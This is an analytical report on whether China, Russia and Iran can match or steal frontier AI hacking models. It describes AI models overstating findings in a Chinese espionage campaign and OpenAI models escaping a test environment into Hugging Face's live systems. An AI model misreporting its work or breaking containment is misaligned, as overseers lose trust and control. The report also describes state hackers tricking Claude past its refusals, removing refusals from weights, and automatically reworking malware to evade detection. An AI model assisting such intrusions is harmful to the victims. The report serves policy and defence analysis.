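# Whether China, Russia and Iran will match or steal frontier AI hacking systems

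## Frontier AI hacking systems and the five ways a state could obtain one

A frontier AI hacking system combines one of the most capable AI models of its day with software tools. It can search programs for security flaws, write attacks that exploit them and move through a computer network with little human help. American companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, make the strongest of these systems and decide who may use them. China, Russia and Iran all run hacking operations against the United States and its allies, so each has an interest in obtaining one, as do criminal groups.

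### What changed in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had spent the previous weeks using the model to find thousands of zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Every major operating system and web browser had some. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long to people with no commitment to using them safely, so it gave defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners, which included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software were to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems, with up to $100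 million of free use.

Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but could rarely write an exploit, the code that uses a flaw to make a system do what an attacker wants. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports a test in which both models were given the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these tasks, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, any developer that builds a good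 enough coding model will also have one that can hack.

Anthropic could show outsiders little of its evidence at the time because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, then passed on an estimate that OpenAI was about six months behind. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month as Mythos Preview and also finished the range in three of ten attempts, according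 to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The frontier has moved several times since. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, and had a weaker model answer questions on risky subjects. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

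The strongest announced models for hacking are now Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply for access. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra trained for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI offers it only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised vulnerability research and security testing. Someone who obtained Mythos Preview today would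 be three releases behind.

### Weights, safeguards and agents

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model handles text and code well, and it is the expensive part. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year. Running the finished model takes only the file and enough specialised chips, so anyone who obtains the file avoids the cost of training. A large model can still require a great many chips. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights.

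A closed model, such as Claude or the GPT models, stays on computers that its developer controls. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers without access to the weights. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone can download them, run them privately and modify them. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in releasing open-weight models.

The difference matters most for safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit what a model will do for a user. OpenAI uses several of these with Astra. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate programs that watch for abuse, and later checks for patterns of abuse and shuts down offenders. The other layers exist partly because the model doesn't refuse every harmful request. On OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model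 past its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's refusals are trained into its weights, so they are copied along with them, but anyone who has the weights can often train the refusals away with little effort, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Filters, monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's test tasks, the testers repeated the requests a few times.

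A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps on its own. The surrounding software, called a scaffold, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next step. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold with Mythos Preview. It put the program under test and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw. The model read the code, formed guesses and ran the program to test them. To spread the search, a first pass rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting, and separate copies of the model started on the most promising files. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

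### From a flaw to stolen data

The oldest zero-day this method found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver confirms which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked where a confirmed stretch ended but not where it began. An attacker could therefore send a starting point so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the code would treat that point as both below the gap and above everything confirmed so far. It would then delete the only entry in the list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. Each line looks harmless on its own, and the flaw is visible only to a reader who considers several together. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it.

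A crash alone does not give an attacker access, however. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, distinguish a proof of concept, which shows that an attacker can trigger a flaw, from a working exploit, which gives the attacker some new power over the machine. Getting from the first to the second can be hard. Another old flaw that Mythos Preview found, in the video software FFmpeg, lets an attacker write a few stray bytes into memory, but Anthropic's researchers doubted that anyone could turn it into a working exploit. Modern systems also isolate programs from one another, so an attacker often needs a chain of exploits, each opening the way to the next. Mythos Preview built such a chain in Linux that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

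Exploits are one part of an intrusion. Attackers first study the target, then gain access through a flaw, a deceptive e-mail or a stolen password. Once inside, they collect more passwords, raise their privileges from an ordinary user's to an administrator's and move from machine to machine until they reach the data they came for. They then copy it out, preferably without setting off an alarm. Many intrusions involve no zero-day. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that 82 per cent of intrusions detected in 2025 used no malicious software, as attackers often log in with stolen credentials.

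### What a model needs before it is a capability

To turn a model into a hacking capability, a state needs agent software, computing power, knowledge of its targets and people to run the operation.

Cheng and colleagues describe a test of exploit writing that shows the effect of agent software. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview took full control of the V8 process on 21 of them. Only one other entry took full control, on two flaws, and it used its developer's proprietary agent software. No model other than Mythos Preview did so with the standard agent software.

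Computing power determines how long and how widely an agent can search. AISI measures it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and models on its cyber ranges were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The OpenBSD flaw came out of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Anyone who rents a model pays the developer for this computing, while anyone who holds the weights has to supply the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, so Russia and Iran have to find theirs in the remainder.

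Tests give the model much of the information it needs about a target. In ExploitGym, another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues report on, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. A real attacker has to learn which software and versions a ministry or power company runs, and what its security staff watch for. A model can find out some of this for itself, but some of it takes years of earlier intrusions to learn.

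In two recent cases, AI hacking still depended on people. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, Claude did most of the hands-on work but also invented results, so the Chinese operators had to check its output. CSIS describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 in which one capable person, using Claude Code and ChatGPT, directed every stage.

All three states already have such people. China's Ministry of State Security and its armed forces run large hacking programmes, mainly for espionage, and also hire private contractors. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, directs the hackers whom security firms call Fancy Bear or APT28, and Russia's other intelligence services have their own hacking units. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps and its Ministry of Intelligence direct groups that spy on governments and companies and have also destroyed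 victims' data.

### Five routes

A state without a frontier model of its own can go about getting the use of one in five ways.

| Route | What the taker gets | What is still missing | Can the developer cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a foreign model through accounts | The model's skill, running on the developer's chips | The weights, whatever the safeguards block, and privacy, since the developer can monitor use | Yes, by banning accounts or withdrawing the model, though new accounts can replace banned ones |
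| Distillation: training a model on a stronger one's answers | A model of its own with part of the stronger one's skill | Whatever the answers do not pass on; chips for training and running | Only in part: it can block the accounts that collect answers but cannot recall answers already collected |
| Building or downloading a rival | Full control, with no foreign safeguards | Whatever distance remains to the frontier; chips, and for a builder also skilled staff | No |
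| Stealing weights | The original model, with refusals that the thief may be able to remove | Chips to run it, the developer's agent software, and every later version | Not once a copy has left |
| Recruiting insiders, people with legitimate access | Whatever the person can reach: methods, code, passwords, perhaps weights | The means to put it to use | It can end the person's access but cannot take back what they have passed on |

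Cutting off accounts also hurts the developer. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, including businesses and governments in allied countries.

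Safeguards on accounts also limit distillation. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request for an exploit, Anthropic answers with the older Opus 4.8 instead. Someone collecting answers about exploits would therefore be copying the weaker model, unless they phrased their requests in a way the filters missed.

A developer has to guard against theft in advance. RAND, an American research organisation, grades such protection on a five-step scale, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights, among its measures for Astra. Developers can also leak code. Goldstein notes that Anthropic accidentally put 512,000 lines of its own code on the internet in March 2026, and he takes this as a sign that containing the models themselves will probably fail. The example does not support so strong a conclusion, because a leak of this sort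 reveals at most the software around a model, not its weights.

A state that relies on building or downloading a system can also wait. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months (late November 2026 to May 2027).

### Matching in tests and matching in operations

A state can match frontier AI hacking systems in tests without matching them in operations, and vice versa. Two models match in tests when they score alike on the same tasks under the same limits. AISI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the older closed model whose scores a newer open-weight model resembles, then counting the months between their release dates. A state matches in operations when its hackers, using their own model, can break into the same kinds of target as quickly and quietly as they could with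 the best model in existence.

AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger a security alert, so a model could complete one using methods that a competent security team would spot at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026, before Mythos, that attacks by models at the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Reliability also matters more in real attacks, where an attacker may get only one try with an exploit.

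Tests can also understate the gap between models. To keep its results comparable over the years, AISI limits each of its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. The newest models gain the most from a larger allowance, so two models with equal scores under the limit may score differently with more tokens. But a hacker may not need the better model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, for which a model some way behind the frontier may be good enough.

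After the Mythos announcement, CSIS still called autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational" and judged the gap between the laboratory and actual attackers significant, "for now". In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had obtained credentials, found a zero-day and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a containment failure by the people in charge, who had lowered the safeguards and set no boundary they could enforce. The models nonetheless broke into a real company's network, and no state's hackers were directing them.

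## The Chinese espionage campaign run through Claude in 2025

Ten months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a hacking group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used an American model against real targets. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, and traced it to the group, which it labelled GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's term for people it catches abusing AI). *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, describes the campaign.

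The group targeted about thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Press accounts have sometimes confused the number targeted with the number breached. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise one of the most detailed accounts, begins by saying that thirty organisations were breached.

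### Who did what

The group built a program around Claude Code. One instance of Claude broke an attack into small technical jobs and handed them to other instances. The program tracked progress, gathered the results and moved the attack from one stage to the next. It connected Claude to ordinary security software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to tools.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators disguised their requests. They posed as staff of legitimate security firms running defensive tests, and they split the attacks into jobs that each looked harmless alone. They also spread the jobs over many accounts and sent their traffic through a private network that hid its origin.

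| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked an organisation and entered it into the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued services and mapped networks, for several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Finding and testing flaws | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit (1 to 4 hours) | Approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
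| Passwords and movement | Collected credentials and tried them on one system after another | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to take out (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Records | Wrote up the whole operation | Used the records to resume work or hand it to colleagues |

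The times come from two examples in Anthropic's report. In the first, Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that let outsiders make the target's server send requests for them. It wrote an exploit, confirmed that it worked, then stopped and reported. After an operator approved, it used the exploit to get in and began exploring the internal network. In the second example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later use and summarised what it had taken for an operator.

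People still decided whether to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to get deeper into a target's systems, and which data to take and keep. In its announcement of the report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that Claude did not start testing a target's defences until a person had reviewed its list of findings about that target.

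### Where the figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based the figure on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity, but did not publish the calculation. At the peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, which is faster than any person could type them. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, so Anthropic infers that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

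Anthropic's announcement first gave the peak as thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected it the next day. The wrong figure remained in other accounts, including the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*.

It is not entirely clear what the 80 to 90 per cent measures. The report applies it to tactical work but also puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort", and the announcement applies it to the whole campaign. Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told the US House of Representatives in written testimony in December 2025 that Claude had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tasks. In the two examples with published times, the operators account for between 1 and 14 per cent of the hours, so the estimate looks reasonable for the work of running an attack.

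But it leaves out the building of the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and said people had done. They had to write the software, set up servers and connect Claude to its tools before the first attack could start. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude then did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

### Invented results and ordinary tools

Claude often overstated what it had found. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Checking its output slowed the operators down, and Anthropic considers such mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures how much of the work Claude did, including some that was worthless. Graham told the House that most of the attempted intrusions failed.

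The tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own software mainly connected them to Claude. Graham saw no attack technique that was new to security specialists.

Anthropic and its critics agree on these facts but draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic argues that if a group can get this far by organising common tools, other groups, including those with less skill and money, can quickly do the same. The critics argue that because the tools are common, defenders already know how to detect the attack.

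### The dispute over the evidence

Much of the criticism concerned what Anthropic had left out of its report. After an intrusion, investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers. As Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, anyone who finds the same traces on their own network can infer that the same campaign hit them. Anthropic published no indicators and named no victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no intelligence that defenders could act on. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer.

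Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others it has agreements with. That helps those partners defend themselves, but everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened.

Other critics doubted that Claude had added much. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary software could have done as well. This is the strongest objection, because security testers automated scanning and password guessing long before language models existed. A high rate of requests shows that the work was automated, but not whether older software could have done it.

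*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites researchers who had found that agents could not yet complete tasks of many steps without human help. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that he asked why the models gave the attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time, but Anthropic never claimed that success rate.

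Doubts about what AI agents can do now look weaker. Researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT in 2025 to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, with a framework that CyberScoop considers similar. Michael Coates, a former chief information security officer who testified alongside Graham, cited a Stanford test on a live network in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had finished AISI's 32-step range. These results make Anthropic's account easier to believe, though they don't show what an older Claude did in September 2025.

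People who think the campaign mattered mostly accept that its techniques were old. Coates said the critical development was the use of AI to coordinate a whole attack. Woodward and Rogoyski cite independent analysts who thought the orchestration and the volume of work were new. Skilled hackers are scarce, so every state has to choose which targets deserve their time. If one operator using AI can do the work of ten people, a hacking programme can pursue targets it would otherwise have ignored, even if an expert team could have carried out each intrusion by hand.

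The evidence linking the campaign to China varies in strength. Klein said that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets matched what the Ministry of State Security would want. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and weekends off, and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Anyone in the same time zone might keep such hours, and a careful impostor could imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not discuss. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

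SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, noted that claims of this size are usually backed by published indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies, though these can take time. Congress took up the case within weeks, relying largely on Anthropic's evidence. Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security called the company to testify and described the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the facts in Anthropic's report better than the company's own phrase, "without substantial human intervention". MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the group as having a "likely China nexus" but relies on Anthropic's report for what the group did.

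The published record is enough to establish how far people were involved and how ordinary the techniques were, because Anthropic conceded both points even though they weakened its headline claim. The number of victims, the claim that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the link to the Chinese state still depend on logs that only Anthropic and its partners have seen.

### Why a Chinese group used an American model

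Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude, because it could have run a private model at home and American developers have large security teams that were likely to notice it. She concluded that the hackers wanted Anthropic to expose them, as a message to Washington. But the group went to great trouble to hide its traffic and its purpose, which fits poorly with her conclusion.

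Graham has a simpler explanation, that the group probably chose Claude because it codes well and can work as an agent. He also argued that American restrictions on chip exports had left the group no choice, and that looser restrictions would let China build models that no American company could monitor. Anthropic campaigns for those restrictions, and nothing it has published shows that the group had no alternative. Still, the group cared about secrecy and accepted the risk of working on an American company's servers, so it must have thought Claude considerably better than anything it could run itself.

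Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm. At the December hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026), a congressman asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the group had hidden its traffic, divided up its tasks and deceived the model. Automated checks had raised the alarm, and human investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. The group may therefore have had Claude's help for up to three and a half weeks.

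Banning the accounts removed the group's access to Claude but little else. The group kept the data it had already copied, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams. The group presumably also kept its framework and could adapt it to another model.

Since then, frameworks like GTG-1002's have become easier to get, because publicly available agent software such as PentAGI provides much of what the group had to build for itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a Russian espionage operation. It concludes that every class of attacker the company investigated now works the way GTG-1002 did. People still choose the targets and review the results.

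One of the later groups, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations but concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which would be odd for a state espionage team. Their AI agents also searched for new flaws around the clock, which Anthropic had not seen from GTG-1002. The agents found several in a major security product and, in one month, more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment.

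All the hacking cases in that report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos-class models, though it can count only the misuse it detects. As far as anyone has shown, hackers who use accounts have worked only with Anthropic's weaker models.

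## Russian and Iranian hackers working with foreign AI models

Russia and Iran both have active hacking services, but neither has a frontier model. A Chinese hacker who loses access to Claude can switch to a strong Chinese model. Russian and Iranian hackers usually have to find another foreign one, so their AI-assisted hacking depends heavily on what they can do with models that others built and may control. The public record is fairly detailed on Russia but much thinner on Iran, where press coverage has sometimes made the evidence look stronger than it is.

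### A Russian spying campaign that ran on Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a group it labels GTG-20006 had used Claude at every stage of an espionage campaign. Anthropic identified one operator as a Russian speaker with the handle JackPoterz, and said its findings were consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

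Microsoft had already gone further in July, when it attributed the hijacking of guest Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues in several countries to a branch of Midnight Blizzard (Microsoft 2026). The hijacking resembled an earlier operation by APT28, the GRU's hackers, but the group's phishing (tricking people into giving up access), its way of copying e-mail and its choice of victims all matched Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic says that GTG-20006 used the same hotel method. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the two investigations were not separate. But Microsoft saw the attacks from the victims' side and Anthropic saw what the hackers asked Claude to do, which makes this case better corroborated than GTG-1002.

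Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, including ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a few in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa. The figure is a minimum, because the group scanned the e-mail and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

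The group's other main interest was drone technology. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days analyzing the system and learned its design, parts and suppliers, as well as some details of a product the maker had not announced. A list of suppliers is useful to Russia in its war with Ukraine because it shows which companies to spy on next.

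The group also took e-mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. The group used AI to extract and sort the stolen data, which came to hundreds of gigabytes.

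Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks, but a person still chose each target. Otherwise the operators mainly worked on their instructions to Claude, which they kept in reusable files and rewrote whenever part of the process needed improving. Some routine jobs, such as renewing stolen access to cloud accounts and copying what was in them, ran on a schedule with nobody involved. In GTG-1002's campaign, by contrast, operators had approved each move from one stage to the next.

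### The loop that rebuilt detected malware

Security products recognise much malicious software by its signature, a pattern that analysts take from a known sample. Spies used to build a custom set of tools and use it until a security company found a sample and blocked it for all its customers. Skilled people then had to build a replacement, so a single detection could make much more work for the attackers than for the defenders.

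GTG-20006 used AI agents to rebuild its malware automatically. The agents monitored whether security products flagged the malware. When one did, they altered and retested the malware until the product no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use.

Defenders still have to obtain a sample, analyse it, write a signature that doesn't also block innocent programs, and get it onto customers' machines. The attacker can now respond to a new signature with some computing time instead of a week of a specialist's work. Some of the group's malware also stopped the victim's computer from receiving new signatures at all.

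Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". That qualification matters because Anthropic has not published how often the rebuilding loop ran, how long a rebuild took or how long a rebuilt version survived before a security product caught it again.

The loop is also limited because changing a program until a scanner ignores it does not change what the hackers do with it. Microsoft recognised the group by habits that rebuilding the program does not change, such as persuading people to approve the hackers' own login on a genuine Microsoft page, a method Microsoft does not consider fundamentally new. Anthropic had evidence from the group's activity on Claude. Automated rebuilding hurts organisations that depend on signatures more than those that also watch for odd logins and redirected traffic.

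### A Chinese model inside Russian malware

Russian hackers had tried another way of using foreign AI a year earlier. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from Ukraine's computer emergency response team, describes a malicious program called LAMEHUG. It reached government bodies as an attachment to e-mails that appeared to come from a ministry official. Once opened, it collected basic facts about the computer, searched the usual folders for documents and sent copies to the attackers.

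Plenty of malware does this, but LAMEHUG was unusual because it contained plain-language descriptions of its tasks and used a language model to turn them into commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The program reached it through Hugging Face, the hosting company that OpenAI's models broke into in 2026. CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence.

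Analysts at IBM pointed out that attackers could use this method to change tactics during an intrusion without sending new software, and that such programs might be harder for security products to detect. LAMEHUG looks like an experiment. The method probably added little, because listing a computer's hardware and copying its documents takes a few commands that any competent programmer could have written in advance. The model was also small, with 32 billion weights, and Kimi K3 is almost 90 times as large.

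Using an open-weight model gave the hackers some protection. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a similar program, HONESTCUE, which uses Google's Gemini model to write part of its code. Google had not tied it to any campaign and thought one person or a small group was testing it. Google can disable HONESTCUE by closing the accounts it uses. Hugging Face could likewise have refused LAMEHUG's requests, but Alibaba could not have taken back the weights, and APT28 could have moved the model to its own server.

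### Russia's models, chips and people

Russian companies make their own language models, including GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sber and YandexGPT from the internet company Yandex. A Russian intelligence service would have good reason to prefer these, because Sber would not pass the service's prompts to Microsoft. The operators of GTG-20006 used Claude instead, which suggests that they thought the Russian models were considerably worse at writing code or running as agents. LAMEHUG's use of a foreign model is weaker evidence of this, because it had to contact the model from inside Ukrainian government networks, where a connection to a Russian company would have stood out.

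Russia's main limit seems to be hardware. TrendAI (2026), Trend Micro's business-security arm, calls Russia a "Hardware-capped militarizer". In its report for the year before, Trend Micro described the country as a "Sovereign Fortress" that applies AI to warfare and surveillance and tries to make up for the hardware it lacks. Russia has to share the computing power left over by the United States and China with all of Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states. Western export controls have barred sales of advanced chips to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Smugglers can get around these controls, but it is hard to smuggle enough chips to train a frontier model.

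Running a finished model for a few hundred hackers takes far fewer chips than training one. Even a country that could never train a rival to Claude could probably find enough chips to run a good open-weight model for its own intelligence services. Russia's chip shortage therefore limits its ability to build models more than its hackers' ability to use them.

There is no shortage of skilled hackers. APT28, which TrendAI calls Pawn Storm, used a zero-day in Microsoft Office at the start of 2026 (TrendAI, 2026). GTG-20006 had its own Windows malware and tools for attacking phones. But training frontier models takes people with different skills, and many Russian engineers and researchers left the country after 2022.

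### What Iranian groups have done with AI

Google (2025) reported late that year that state hackers from countries including Iran, North Korea and China had tried to misuse AI for tasks ranging from scouting targets to extracting data. According to ITPro's account of Google's February 2026 report, the Iranian group APT42 used Gemini and other models to research potential victims and write convincing phishing e-mails tailored to their biographies. The group also had Gemini translate and explain local phrases and references, which could help it avoid the awkward language that is one sign of phishing. Google disrupted the activity and disabled the accounts and other assets involved, according to Security Affairs, a cybersecurity news site.

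Another group, CyberAv3ngers, attacks industrial equipment, and American authorities link it to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. OpenAI disclosed in 2024 that the group had been using ChatGPT. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*, drawing on TrendAI's *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats*, reports that the group asked about electricity grids and contractors in Jordan, and about the factory-set passwords of industrial devices. Manufacturers print many of those passwords in their manuals, so ChatGPT mostly saved the group time searching.

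Anthropic's September report describes Iranian influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway opinion, but no Iranian hacking cases. This is only weak evidence that Iranian hackers are unwilling or unable to use AI, because Anthropic published only its most notable cases and can see only activity on its own models.

TrendAI's summary of early 2026 has a similar gap. It describes Chinese and North Korean groups using AI but doesn't mention AI in its account of the Iranian ones. One Iranian group began scanning for a newly announced flaw in Ivanti software within days, and others tampered by hand with fuel-tank gauges in the United States. But TrendAI also left AI out of its entry for Russia, and two days later Microsoft reported that Russian hackers had used AI for much of the work in the hotel campaign. A security company that examines malware and break-ins often can't tell whether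 hackers used AI, but the company that runs the model can.

In all these Iranian cases the hackers used AI for research, translation and writing. In none of them did an AI agent work its way through a victim's network, as Claude did for GTG-20006. Google's later assessments are more alarming, but they describe attackers in general. In February Google saw no "paradigm shift" among state groups. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of AI models. In September Google warned that criminals and state hackers increasingly used AI to automate and enlarge their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Iran may be part of that trend, but the published cases don't show that it is.

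### The attack on a British power plant

In August 2026 the *Telegraph* reported that hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. Nobody has published any evidence that AI played a part in the attack.

The rest of the story is also less certain than most headlines suggested. The British government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but has not blamed Iran or anyone else. The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* adds that officials have not named the plant or explained how the attackers got in. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) notes that almost everything known about the attack comes from the *Telegraph*'s article. Robert M. Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, thinks Iran was probably responsible. But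 he warns that another country could have staged the attack to look Iranian, and says "probably isn't enough in geopolitics".

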